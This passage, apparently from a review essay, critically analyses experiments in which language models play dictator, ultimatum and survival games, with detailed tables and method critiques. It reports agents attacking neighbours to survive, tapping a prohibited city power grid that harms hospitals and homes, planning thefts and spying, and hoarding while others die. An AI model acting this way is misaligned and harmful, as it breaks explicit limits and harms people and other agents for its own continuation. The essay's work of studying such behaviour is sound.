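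The arithmetic is the same in both versions, but the moral situation arguably isn't. In the original, neither player has earned the money. In the disguised version, a trader owns an asset and has no obvious reason to give part of it to a financial institution. Most people would presumably refuse too, though Cook and colleagues didn't test this version on people. The change shows that a model's usual gift in a dictator game doesn't predict what it will give in a different story, but it doesn't show that the original gift was just a memorized response.

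### Does the fitted formula reveal a preference?

Cook and colleagues also estimated how strongly each model dislikes inequality. They swap the usual letters and report logarithms, so the figures here are converted to match the formula above. Estimates of β, the aversion to being ahead, run from 1.5 for Phi 4 to 3.7 for OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Llama 4 Maverick is the exception at 0.17, and Gemma 3 has no estimate because its answers never varied. Cook and colleagues take the human β, about 0.42, from a pooled analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi. If they mixed up the letters in that comparison, the human figure would be 0.49, still below one half.

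Taken literally, the estimates for the models are very strange, because a player with a β above 1 would burn a dollar just to be one dollar less ahead. These models never had the option to burn money, so their choices don't show that they would.

The size of the estimates also depends on a noise term, λ, which the dictator game can't measure. Cook and colleagues add it because a model doesn't always give the same answer. They make the probability of each split proportional to exp(U(*p*)/λ), so a larger λ means more erratic choices. The odds of giving half rather than nothing are then exp((β − ½)/λ), and the odds of giving half rather than everything are exp((α + ½)/λ). All the other odds follow from these two, so the data determine only two quantities, which is too few to determine the three unknowns α, β and λ.

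For Phi 4, the estimates are a β of 1.48, an α of 1.82 and a λ of 0.31. Halving λ, lowering β to 0.99 and lowering α to 0.66 leaves the predicted probability of every split unchanged. The dictator game alone therefore can't distinguish a model that strongly dislikes inequality but answers erratically from one that dislikes it less and answers more consistently. Any model that gives half more often than nothing must still have a β above one half, which a reader could infer from the raw answers without fitting anything. This bound supports the direction of the comparison with the human estimate, but not its size.

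Cook and colleagues themselves write that the formula is flexible enough to rationalize "essentially any observed behavior" in this game. A fit becomes informative when it predicts answers that the researcher did not use to make it. One way to get such answers is to change the price of giving. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* contains a prompt in which the other player receives four times what the dictator gives up. With $100 to divide, the formula makes these predictions for that version, for the ordinary game and for a version that delivers only a quarter:

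| What the recipient gets per dollar given | Smallest β that leads to a gift | Predicted gift | What each player ends with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $4 | 0.2 | $20 | $80 |
| $1 | 0.5 | $50 | $50 |
| $0.25 | 0.8 | $80 | $20 |

An agent that gives $20, then $50, then nothing fits the formula, with a β between 0.5 and 0.8. An agent that gives $50 every time has learned to give half. It doesn't dislike inequality in the formula's sense, because in the first row it would leave itself $50 and the other player $200.

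Some evidence suggests that the models' splits reflect more than a stock answer. Cook and colleagues compared a model's internal activity when the prompt called it a fair and equitable agent with its activity when the prompt called it a rationally optimizing one. They then added the difference, known as a control vector, to the model's activity while it played. The vector was built from the currency-trade prompts, but it also moved the splits in the ordinary dictator game, towards zero when applied in one direction and towards half in the other. At extreme strengths, even Gemma 3 began to share. So the two games draw on something common inside the model. But since the vector comes from prompts that told the model what kind of agent to be, the common element might be a readiness to act out such instructions rather than a preference the model has without them.

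For now, "this model has a β of 1.5" is best read as shorthand for "this model usually gives half in a standard dictator game." We can't use it to predict how the model would share food in a survival game, where the giver may lose its place in the game by sharing.

### Offers to a player who can refuse

*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026, IZA discussion paper) compared ten models with people. The human results come from an experiment that Andersen and colleagues published in 2011, with 916 participants in villages in Northeast India. The pot ranged from 20 rupees, less than two hours' local wages, to 20,000 rupees, about 1,600 hours' wages. As the pot grew, proposers offered a smaller share and responders rejected low offers less often.

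Those proposers offered only 19% on average, less than half the usual 40%. Much of this is probably due to the instructions, which explain that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer, and that a proposer should therefore offer as little as possible. Andersen and colleagues chose this wording to draw out low offers, so that they could see when responders reject them. A model that offers 35% under these instructions is more generous than these villagers were, but offers a little less than people usually do.

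Polachek and colleagues gave the models nearly the same instructions, added a pot of 200,000 rupees and asked each model for 150 decisions in every condition. They also had each model play the dictator game, which Andersen and colleagues had not asked people to do. The averages below leave out the largest pot, which the human proposers never saw.

| Proposer | Average ultimatum offer | Offers more as a proposer than it gives as a dictator |
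| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | No |
| GPT-4o | 34% | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | Yes, except with the largest pot |
| GPT-4 | 23% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | Yes |
| People | 19% | Not tested |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | No |

DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the textbook selfish player. It almost always gave nothing in the dictator game, and its most common offer in the ultimatum game was one rupee. In its written reasoning, it considered how little it could offer without being rejected.

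Five models gave more in the dictator game than they offered in the ultimatum game, the reverse of what people typically do. Polachek and colleagues take this as a sign that these models fail to grasp the threat of rejection. The models could also have offered less in the ultimatum game because its prompt contains a longer argument for a low offer. That prompt has a whole paragraph on why the responder will accept anything and the proposer should offer the minimum, while the dictator prompt has only two sentences in favor of a low gift. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need prompts that argue equally strongly for low amounts in both games, or that don't argue for them at all.

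All the prompts also tell the model to respond as if it were human, so these figures show how models imitate a person under pressure to be stingy. They are a poor guide to what a model gives without such instructions.

In half of the conditions, Polachek and colleagues told the models that they already had 493 rupees. Nine of the ten models offered less in those conditions, although the difference was very small for DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5. Andersen and colleagues had found no significant effect of prior wealth in people. In a survival game, each player's stock changes every turn, so an agent's willingness to give might change with its own holdings even if the other players' needs stay the same. A baseline should therefore include givers who hold different amounts.

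### When a model offers more than half

Some models offer the responder more than they keep. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six models divide sums from $10 to $10,000, either for themselves or as advisers to a person. The other player was either a person or another AI. The prompts were short and contained no advice about strategy. GPT-5 mini offered the least, 7.5% on average, followed by Gemma 3 27B at 23%, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 at 33% and Llama 3.3 70B at 44%. Mistral 7B offered 62% and Llama 3.2 3B offered 68%.

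As in the Federal Reserve study, the model's role made a large difference. Llama 3.3 70B's offers averaged 44% overall, but Araujo and Uhlig estimate that it offered about 92% of a $10 pot when it played for itself and about 20% when it advised a person.

Araujo and Uhlig first suggested that training models to be polite and helpful had made them give away too much. They also noticed that the models' explanations repeatedly mentioned the risk of rejection. Mistral, for example, recommended keeping $1 and offering $9 to make sure of getting something. In a revised version, Araujo and Uhlig put this explanation first and say that the altruistic offers "actually reflect acceptance risk".

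If they are right, we can learn almost nothing from these offers about how the models would treat a player in need. A starving player in a survival game can't punish a stingy neighbour by destroying the neighbour's food, so a model that gives only to avoid rejection would have no reason to give.

Fear of rejection may not fully explain the models' offers. Araujo and Uhlig asked each model for the smallest share it would accept as a responder. The average was 36% for Llama 3.2 3B and 47% for Mistral 7B, both well below what they offered. Fear of rejection can explain the gap only if these models predict that other responders will require a much larger share than they would themselves. The models' explanations aren't firm evidence, since a model can produce a plausible reason that had no part in its choice, and Araujo and Uhlig warn against relying on them.

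A better test is to remove the threat of rejection and see whether the offer falls. Nobody has done this with identical prompts for these six models, but two of them have counterparts in the Federal Reserve study. Gemma 3 27B gave nothing there as a dictator, so its average offer of 23% as a proposer could well come from fear of rejection. Yet it offered far less to people than to other AIs, although people are the ones known for rejecting low offers. A slightly later version of Mistral 7B gave 44 to 49% as a dictator. If the two versions behave alike, fear of rejection might explain why Mistral 7B offered 62% as a proposer instead of about half, but not why it offered the first half.

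Most of the newest models in these comparisons date from 2025. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) also tests four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, with only ten simulated ultimatum games per condition. Its prompts assign each proposer an attitude, such as greedy or selfless. A selfless proposer should have kept no more than 30% of the pot, but the models did not consistently do so. Because this test measures how well models follow an assigned role, it doesn't show what these newer models offer by default.

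### Gifts that earn a reputation

Dictator and ultimatum games usually end after one decision, but players in a survival game meet again and remember who helped. The donor game models this by repeating the donation game with changing pairs. The receiver may never repay the giver, though later donors can see how each player has treated others.

Suppose a gift costs the giver 1 unit and brings the receiver 3. If the giver later meets one donor who knows about the gift, the giver gains on average when the gift raises the chance of receiving 3 units from that donor by more than about 33 percentage points. If two later donors know about it, an increase of more than about 17 percentage points with each is enough.

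In 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes ran a donor game over several generations with societies of LLM agents, each society made up of copies of a single model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet societies ended up with the most resources, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Araujo and Uhlig summarize the result as cooperation that varies markedly with the type of model. The result describes societies more than individual agents, because a small difference in early generosity can grow as agents respond to each other's records. All three models are two years old, so the ranking shouldn't be assumed to hold for their successors. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) uses the same kind of payoffs, so a repeat with current models would be fairly simple to set up.

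A dictator game is a useful first look at a model, but it is a poor baseline for a particular survival game because reputation, role and wealth can all change what an agent gives. The closest baseline is the same survival game with a sufficiency ratio comfortably above 1 and everything else unchanged, including the prompt, the number of turns and what players can see of one another's past. If an agent gives at 80% of its opportunities there and at 30% when food runs short, researchers have to explain the 50-point drop.

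## Survival simulations: giving, hoarding and killing

Unlike in a dictator game, a player left with nothing in a survival simulation drops out. The simplest of these simulations puts two agents side by side in a world with no food.

### Two agents and no food

Masumori and Ikegami modelled their world on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple programmed agents compete for sugar on a grid. Their grid is 30 squares by 30, and an agent sees only the squares around it. In the no-food trial, an agent's 20 units of energy last 20 steps if it stands still and 10 if it keeps moving.

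An agent that kills its neighbour at the start takes the neighbour's energy and roughly doubles its own survival time. A gift only transfers survival time, because the giver loses as much energy as the receiver gains. Neither act can save anyone, since the grid has no energy sources and both agents eventually run out. But the agents don't know this, and their standing instructions mention energy sources on the grid, so they have some reason to think a longer search would find one.

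The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model attacked or shared. For the last two columns, Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt.

| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared, "game" prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
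| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The standard deviations reported for the number of gifts also point to six trials per model and prompt, so 83.3% means five of the six trials and 16.7% means one. By the same arithmetic, all 17 of GPT-4.1-mini's gifts came in a single trial.

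Only GPT-4o and the two Gemini models attacked. Three models neither attacked nor shared under the standard prompt, and in many trials the two agents searched for food together until both died. Attacks did not follow model size, although Masumori and Ikegami write in their introduction that aggression appeared only in larger models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lighter of the two Gemini models, attacked as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

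Claude 3.5 Haiku's gifts are also hard to interpret. Both agents start with the same amount of energy, so an early gift leaves the receiver better off than the giver. It shows that the model is willing to give up energy, but it doesn't rescue the other agent. To test for rescue, a researcher would have to start one agent with 35 units and the other with 5, and put food where an agent could reach it with 10 units but not with 5.

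### Instinct or role

Masumori and Ikegami infer from the effect of the extra sentence that GPT-4o's attacks may come from "genuine survival instincts". In their interpretation, GPT-4o attacked when it treated the threat as real and mostly stopped when it treated the situation as only a game.

The drop fits another explanation at least as well. GPT-4o may have been continuing a story about starvation, in which desperate characters do desperate things, and the extra sentence gave it a different kind of story. The other models don't settle the matter. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials under both prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash went from half to none. (The discussion of Gemini 2.5 Flash in the paper has this backwards and has it giving up attacks only under the standard prompt.)

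A second experiment in the same paper helps test the idea of a survival instinct. Masumori and Ikegami told single agents to fetch a treasure to the north. The path was safe in one condition and crossed poison in the other, which the prompt described as deadly. If a single drive to stay alive caused both killing for energy and refusing to enter the poison, the same models should do both.

A strong preference for staying alive doesn't by itself explain why a model attacks its neighbour. GPT-4o fits that explanation, since it went for the treasure in all the safe trials but only a third of the poisoned ones. But Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that shared most and never attacked, did the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked its neighbour in half of its trials but entered the poison every time.

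One agent wrote "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Another justified an attack by saying that its neighbour had already attacked it. Under the rules an attack kills, so this second agent should already have been dead. Either some attacks failed or the agent misread its situation. If attacks can fail, the attack rate overstates the number of deaths.

The no-food trial also lacks a matching trial with food. The closest comparison is a larger simulation with up to 60 agents and food that grows back, where GPT-4o often shared and only occasionally attacked over 1,000 steps. This suggests that shortage affects GPT-4o's behaviour, but we can't tell how much, because the larger simulation also had offspring, more neighbours and a much longer future to plan for.

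### Four agents and one battery

In Mohammadi and Yavari's simulation, DECIDE-SIM, agents cannot attack each other. An agent dies only if it fails to get enough power and no other agent gives it any. In the scarce condition, four copies of a model start with 10 units of power each and use 1 unit a turn for 13 turns. A shared battery holds another 10 units, and an agent in the battery room can draw between 0.5 and 5 units a turn. Elsewhere on the map, an agent can take 10 units at a time from a city power grid. The prompt forbids this because the grid supplies hospitals and homes, and tapping it directly harms people.

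Mohammadi and Yavari calculate in an appendix that an agent needs 12.5 units to reach the end. Each agent starts with 10, so it is 2.5 short, which is exactly an equal share of the battery. The group has the 50 units it needs, a sufficiency ratio of 1.

However, 12.5 units cover only 12 turns, with half a unit left over, and an agent shuts down when its power reaches zero. The plan works if the simulation ends before it deducts power for turn 13. If it does deduct power for that turn, each agent needs a little over 13 units and the group needs more than 52, so at least one agent must shut down however they share.

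Suppose 12.5 is correct, and two agents reach the battery first and take 5 units each. Each then has 2.5 units more than it needs, and each of the other two is 2.5 units short, so two gifts of 2.5 units would save everyone.

The table shows the results for each of the eleven models. In the plentiful condition, agents start with 30 units each, more than twice what they need. Each count is an average for a group of four agents over ten runs.

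| Model | Grid taps, plentiful | Grid taps, scarce | Gifts, scarce | Agents surviving, scarce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 36.0 | 0 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 34.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 31.3 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 70B) | 18.0 | 21.0 | 0 | 97.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.2 | 13.8 | 0.5 | 92.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 92.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.4 | 0 | 67.5% |
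| Mistral Nemo | 4.8 | 4.5 | 0.3 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.9 | 2.6 | 0 | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 45% |

### Did anyone refuse to help?

The gifts column totals 24 across 110 scarce runs, and GPT-4o-mini made 16 of those gifts. Mohammadi and Yavari conclude that none of the models cooperated. That is a little too strong for GPT-4o-mini, and a count of zero doesn't mean much for some of the other models. Nobody needs a gift in the plentiful condition. In the scarce condition, all the agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, o4-mini and Qwen 2.5 72B survived on grid power, so none of them needed a gift either.

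In the 50 scarce runs of the five models at the bottom of the table, 89 of the 200 agents died, and the groups made three gifts in total. Claude 3.5 Haiku's groups almost never used the grid but emptied the battery. Since the battery holds just enough for four equal shares, any power that one agent lacked must have been in another agent's store. Their survival rate of 45% is close to what we would see if two agents took 5 units each and the other two got nothing.

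Llama 3.3 70B is the most extreme case. Its groups took an average of 54 units from the grid, which more than doubled the total supply, but no agent gave anything to another, and a third of the agents still died.

Even so, the agents with power to spare may not have known that anyone was short, so these deaths don't amount to refusals. Each agent sees where the others are and whether they are still active, but not how much power they have, so an agent in trouble has to tell the others. Claude 3.5 Haiku's groups sent about three messages or invitations per scarce run, compared with eight in the plentiful condition. The prompt also discourages talking with a warning that every turn spent on it uses precious power, although a turn uses 1 unit whatever the agent does.

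The walk to the discussion table is less of an obstacle to giving than it seems, because an agent has few other permitted uses for its turns once the battery is empty. Getting two agents there at the same time is harder. In one run of a later version of the experiment, an agent tried to give power to another agent next to it at the grid, but the transfer failed because they were in the wrong room. The gift count leaves out failed attempts like this one.

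A fairer test would let every agent see how much power the others have and transfer power anywhere on the map. If Claude 3.5 Haiku's groups still lost half their members while the survivors had power to spare, it would be reasonable to conclude that the survivors had refused to help.

### Hoarding what others need

Tapping the grid takes power from people outside the game, who have no moves in it. It is also the clearest example of hoarding in these simulations. In the scarce condition, each agent is 2.5 units short and a single tap gives it 10, so four taps would secure the whole group. Gemini 2.0 Flash's groups averaged 36 taps, which brought in 360 units when the agents were 10 units short in total.

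Some of the heavy users tapped even more when resources were scarce. Compared with the plentiful condition, taps rose by 46% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 29% for o4-mini and 59% for Qwen 2.5 72B. Mohammadi and Yavari found a statistically significant change in five of the eleven models, which were these three, the distilled DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B. The increase for Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, from 0 to 0.9 taps, is tiny in practice. Scarcity made no clear difference for the remaining six models.

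Most of the tapping can't be a response to need, however. Gemini 2.0 Flash's groups tapped the grid about 25 times per run even when every agent already had 30 units and needed only 12.5. Without this comparison, a reader would probably have attributed all 36 taps in the scarce condition to the fear of shutting down.

The agents' written reasoning suggests one cause. In a run where each agent started with 15 units, which is also enough, a Gemini 2.0 Flash agent had 16 units on turn 5 with nine turns to go. It described its power as "dangerously low" and then tapped the grid. This agent either did not work out how much it needed or did not trust the answer. The prompt may also have contributed, since it sets the goal of surviving "by maintaining your personal power", which an agent could take as a reason to keep its level up. A simple control would be to tell each agent at every turn how many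 units it needs to finish.

The models whose agents harmed people most would rank highest on survival alone. The three models that tapped the grid most kept every agent alive, while the two that tapped it least lost more than half of theirs.

### Adding guilt

Mohammadi and Yavari then tried to change the behaviour of two of the heaviest grid users, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 72B, by simulating guilt and satisfaction. Each agent has a score for each feeling. Tapping the grid adds 10 to the guilt score. Giving or receiving power adds 8 to the satisfaction score, and each turn at the discussion table adds 5. Both scores fall by 1 a turn. When either score is high enough, the agent's next prompt includes a short first-person statement, such as "I feel a strong sense of guilt", and an impulse to put things right.

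In the scarce condition, grid taps fell from 36.0 to 8.2 per run for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 31.3 to 6.9 for Qwen 2.5 72B. Most of the drop came from guilt, since the two models still tapped the grid 33.1 and 20.3 times with the satisfaction score alone. When the simulation also stored a memory of each tap and the guilt that followed it, the counts fell further, to 5.7 and 3.9.

Mohammadi and Yavari also report that cooperative behaviour rose by more than 1,000%. For Gemini 2.0 Flash under scarcity, their prosocial score rises from 0.2 to 10.94. Their full results show that the 10.94 is the sum of 10.90 messages and invitations to meet per run and 0.04 gifts per agent per turn, which aren't on the same scale. Gifts make up less than half a percent of the total, so the score mainly measures how much the agents talked and asked each other to meet.

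Gifts increased from none to 2.3 per scarce run in Gemini 2.0 Flash's groups and from none to 0.6 in Qwen 2.5 72B's. All of these agents had already been surviving without gifts, so the increase didn't save any of them.

A simpler intervention produced more gifts. In a comparison condition, the researchers left out the scores and added two fixed instructions to the prompt. One said that the agent feels guilty when it taps the grid, and the other that it feels satisfied and connected to the group when it gives or receives power at the table. Gifts per run were as follows:

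| | Gemini 2.0 Flash, scores | Gemini 2.0 Flash, fixed instructions | Qwen 2.5 72B, scores | Qwen 2.5 72B, fixed instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scarce | 2.3 | 5.5 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Medium | 2.7 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 9.6 |
| Plentiful | 3.6 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 19.4 |

The scores prevented far more grid taps than the fixed instructions in only one of six comparisons, although Mohammadi and Yavari describe the instructions as far less effective. In that comparison, Qwen 2.5 72B under scarcity tapped the grid 20.8 times with the instructions and 6.9 times with the scores. The two methods had similar results in the other five, and in the plentiful condition the instructions led to fewer taps with both models.

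Gift counts alone can be misleading. In the condition in the bottom row, Qwen 2.5 72B's agents made 19.4 gifts of power per run, although they all had far more power than they needed. The prompt had told them that giving feels good. Judged only by the number of gifts, these agents would be the most generous in the study, but their gifts did not improve anyone's chances of survival.

### Starving with food in hand

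DECIDE-SIM's agents often took far more than they needed, but the simulated robots in *Survival Games* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) died with most of their food uneaten.

A robot, the man who owns it and a second person live in an isolated town. A language model plays the robot. The two humans follow fixed rules according to the paper's description of the method, but GPT-4o plays them according to the caption to the results. No real people took part. Each character starts with 15 units of food. They can give food to one another or take it, but nobody can find more.

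Each character needs three meals a day, each one unit of food. At the end of the day, a character who has eaten all three gains one health point, and a character who has eaten fewer loses one point for each missed meal. A character with 3 points who eats nothing dies at the end of that day. Fifteen units last a character five days, so nobody needs anyone else's food until day 6.

Chen and colleagues ran the simulation three times with each model. The averages for the robot were:

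| Model playing the robot | Days survived | Food left at death, out of 15 | Ethical violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 4.3 |
| o4-mini | 2.3 | 12.0 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.0 | 12.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 2.0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.3 | 10.3 | 0 |

No robot came close to the five days that its own supply allowed. The human characters mostly lived longer, three to five days on average, but they also left 4 to 11 units behind. These characters died because they didn't eat, even though they had food.

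An example in the appendix shows how this could happen. The model plans the robot's day hour by hour. The plan includes monitoring food supplies, discussing strategy, helping the owner and reviewing the day's resource management, but only one meal for the robot, at dinner. A robot that eats only one meal in a day loses 2 health points. If it started with 3 points and followed this plan, it would die on the second evening with most of its food left, much like the GPT-4o robots.

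The GPT-4o and o4-mini robots left as much food uneaten as the DeepSeek-V3 robot, and the DeepSeek-R1 robot left the least. These results don't support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the DeepSeek models frequently hoard resources and OpenAI's models show restraint. Uneaten food alone also doesn't show whether an agent was hoarding, saving food for its owner or failing to follow the rules about meals.

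DeepSeek-R1 did commit more violations, but a language model judge counted them, and nearly all were spying. One example of spying in the paper is a robot that watches its owner for a chance to get extra food from him. The judge recorded no theft, physical harm or killing in these 15 runs.

In a follow-up experiment closer to a real shortage, the robot starts with no food, its owner has 10 units and the other person has 100. Chen and colleagues collected only the robot's plan for the first day, ten times per model, so that earlier mistakes about meals could not affect it. DeepSeek-R1's plans contained 36 violations, 17 of them thefts. o4-mini's plans contained two, both thefts, and DeepSeek-V3's contained none. The violations disappeared after the researchers added an instruction to behave ethically.

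This is better evidence of a difference between the models than the full simulation, since the robot needs food and one neighbour has far more than they can use. But it only covers plans, and nobody checked whether DeepSeek-R1 would have carried them out. The prompt also states that, morality aside, one can take other people's food by robbing or stealing, that people are unlikely to give food away, and that avoiding death is always the top priority. A version that mentioned asking for food as prominently as stealing it would show how many of the 17 thefts came from the model rather than the prompt.

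### Agents told to be selfish

In the simulations so far, each model decided how to treat its neighbours. Zhou and colleagues instead assign a moral type to every agent in their hunter-gatherer society. Each run starts with eight agents, two of each type: universal agents care about everybody, reciprocal agents care about those who care in return, kin-focused agents look after their relatives, and selfish agents look after themselves. Children inherit their parents' type. GPT-5-mini plays all the agents, and in most runs they can see one another's type.

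When Zhou and colleagues made plants and prey scarcer, a few agents began to kill. Selfish agents attacked other selfish agents first, reasoning that these would never help or share with them and so were purely competitors. Kin-focused agents also attacked selfish ones to stop them from becoming a threat, while universal agents avoided such attacks. Zhou and colleagues call the killings rare but give no count of them alongside the survival figures.

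The agents were instructed to be selfish, but they targeted other selfish agents even though nothing in their moral type told them to. They seem to have worked out that an agent who cares about others is worth keeping alive because it may help them later. This suggests that in games where players can be removed, an agent known to be generous may be safer than one known to be selfish, even among selfish players.

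Zhou and colleagues also suggest that the killings help explain why selfish agents do so badly under scarcity. Their survival counts give little support for that:

| Runs in which the type was still alive at step 80 | Normal food | Scarce food |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universal | 4 of 8 | 2 of 4 |
| Reciprocal | 2 of 8 | 3 of 4 |
| Kin-focused | 6 of 8 | 0 of 4 |
| Selfish | 2 of 8 | 1 of 4 |

Selfish agents survived in a quarter of the runs both when food was normal and when it was scarce. If scarcity led them to kill one another often enough to affect survival, they should have survived in fewer of the scarce-food runs, although four runs are too few to detect anything but a large change. Kin-focused agents, by contrast, did much worse when food was scarce.

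The killings may also depend on the labels, because an agent that can read "selfish" next to a neighbour's name doesn't have to learn from experience whom to fear. In four other runs the types were hidden, and selfish agents revealed themselves through their aggression and died out every time. Zhou and colleagues repeated the normal-food runs with Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5 and got similar results. They don't report the scarce-food runs for either model, so the evidence of attacks among selfish agents comes only from GPT-5-mini.

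### Newer models

No one appears to have repeated the no-food trial, DECIDE-SIM or *Survival Games* with models released in 2026. The 83.3% attack rate was measured in the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and nobody knows whether its successors would attack, share or do neither.

The closest recent study is *The Energy Society*, which uses small open models such as Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5 9B. Five agents, each a different model, play for 30 rounds and earn energy by answering exam questions. An agent that reaches zero stops playing, but another agent can bring it back with a donation. This makes a rescue much easier to identify than in DECIDE-SIM, because agents can see each other's energy and which agents are active, and they can donate without meeting.

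Whether agents donated energy depended on the goal in their prompt. When the goal was to maximize the whole group's energy, agents gave energy to restart others, and some ran out themselves as a result. When each agent's goal was to maximize its own energy, agents showed no comparable pattern of rescuing others. A separate version added an easy way to sabotage other agents. Agents rarely used it under either goal, though in the competitive setting they sometimes gave one another self-serving advice.

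The rescues may not have served the group's goal of maximizing total energy. A donation transfers energy without creating any, so it raises the total only if the revived agent goes on to earn more than it spends. The larger models in this society consistently spent more than they earned, so reviving one would on average have lowered the total. Perhaps the donors took the cooperative wording as a general request to help, much as Qwen 2.5 72B did when its prompt linked giving with satisfaction.

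Other simulations have rules that would suit a repeat of the older experiments. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents lose energy over time and can die, and they can give energy to a neighbour or take a chosen amount from it. Agents can therefore steal without killing, unlike in the no-food trial. *You Only Align Once* (2026) describes a new Sugarscape with 100 agents that need both sugar and spice. Half of them burn sugar quickly and the other half burn spice quickly, so they have to trade to stay alive. An agent can also promise a transfer and then fail to deliver it. An agent loses a source of food when a trading partner dies, so even a selfish agent has a reason to keep its neighbours alive.

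## So Long Sucker: rescue or elimination when only one can win

Players in So Long Sucker can also gain by keeping a rival in the game, even though only one of them can win.

### The rules

The four designers published their rules in 1964 as *So Long Sucker*. Each player starts with seven chips of one colour and must keep all their chips in view. On each move, a player puts one chip on top of an existing pile or starts a new pile with it. That player then chooses who moves next, and can pick anyone whose colour is not in that pile, including themselves. If all four colours are in the pile, the move goes to the player whose most recent chip lies furthest down.

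When a chip lands on another of the same colour, the player of that colour captures the pile, no matter who played the chip. They permanently discard one chip from it, keep the rest and move next. Any chip they hold of another player's colour is a prisoner. Players can discard prisoners or give them away at any time, but they can't give away chips of their own colour.

A player with no chips stays in the game until someone passes them the move. They are then out unless a player who holds prisoners gives them one to play. If every such player refuses, the move goes back to whoever passed it. The last player left wins, even with no chips. Players can make any agreement at the table, but the rules don't penalize breaking one.

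One willing donor is enough to save a player, provided the donor has a prisoner to give. In games decided by votes, a majority can remove someone even if the rest object. A player with five chips of their own colour but no prisoners can't rescue anyone, so a researcher counting opportunities to give should look only at prisoners.

### A player with no chips asks for help

Suppose the four players hold the following chips:

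| Player | Chips of own colour | Prisoners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 2 | 1 green |
| Blue | 2 | 1 red |
| Green | 2 | 1 yellow |
| Yellow | 0 | 0 |

There are two piles on the table. From bottom to top, the first has a green, a yellow and a red chip, and the second has a green and a blue chip. Blue has just played the blue chip and can pass the move to Red or Yellow. Red would use the move to capture the first pile, so Blue passes it to Yellow, who can't play and asks the others for a chip.

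If they all refuse, Yellow is out and the move returns to Blue. Blue plays a second blue chip on the second pile, captures the pile, discards one of its three chips and keeps the other two. Blue now has 4 chips instead of 3.

Red can prevent this by giving Yellow the green prisoner in exchange for the next move. Yellow starts a new pile with it and passes the move to Red. Red then plays a red chip on the first pile, discards one of the four chips there and keeps the other three, ending up with 4 chips. But nothing forces Yellow to keep the deal. If Yellow passes the move to Blue instead, Red has lost a chip and Blue still captures the second pile.

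The table shows how many chips each player holds after the next capture:

| What happens | Red | Blue | Green | Yellow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone refuses | 3 | 4 | 3 | Out |
| Red gives, Yellow passes the move to Red | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0, still in |
| Red gives, Yellow passes the move to Blue | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0, still in |
| Green gives, Yellow passes the move to Red | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0, still in |
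| Blue gives, Yellow passes the move to Blue | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0, still in |

If Red only wants more chips, a rescue is worthwhile when Yellow is more than 50% likely to keep the deal. Green has no pile to capture, so it would rather let Red provide the chip. Blue does best by refusing. Giving Yellow its red prisoner would also be dangerous, because Yellow could play it on the first pile and capture that pile for Red. The three potential donors therefore have different incentives to help Yellow, even if each wants only to win.

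Red can also eliminate Yellow straight after the rescue without breaking its promise of a single chip. Red captured the first pile, so it moves again and can play a red chip on the second. Yellow's colour is then the only one missing from that pile, so the move must go to Yellow, who again has no chips. If everyone refuses to give Yellow a chip this time, Yellow is out and the move returns to Red.

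Chips are only a rough guide to who is winning. In *The Games Game Theorists Play*, an essay about playing the game with friends, Burnett writes that protecting one's own chips brings little reward and that eliminating another player is seldom a good idea. In his experience, it is usually worth helping a weak player, who may be a useful ally later. By that reasoning, even Blue might benefit from saving Yellow.

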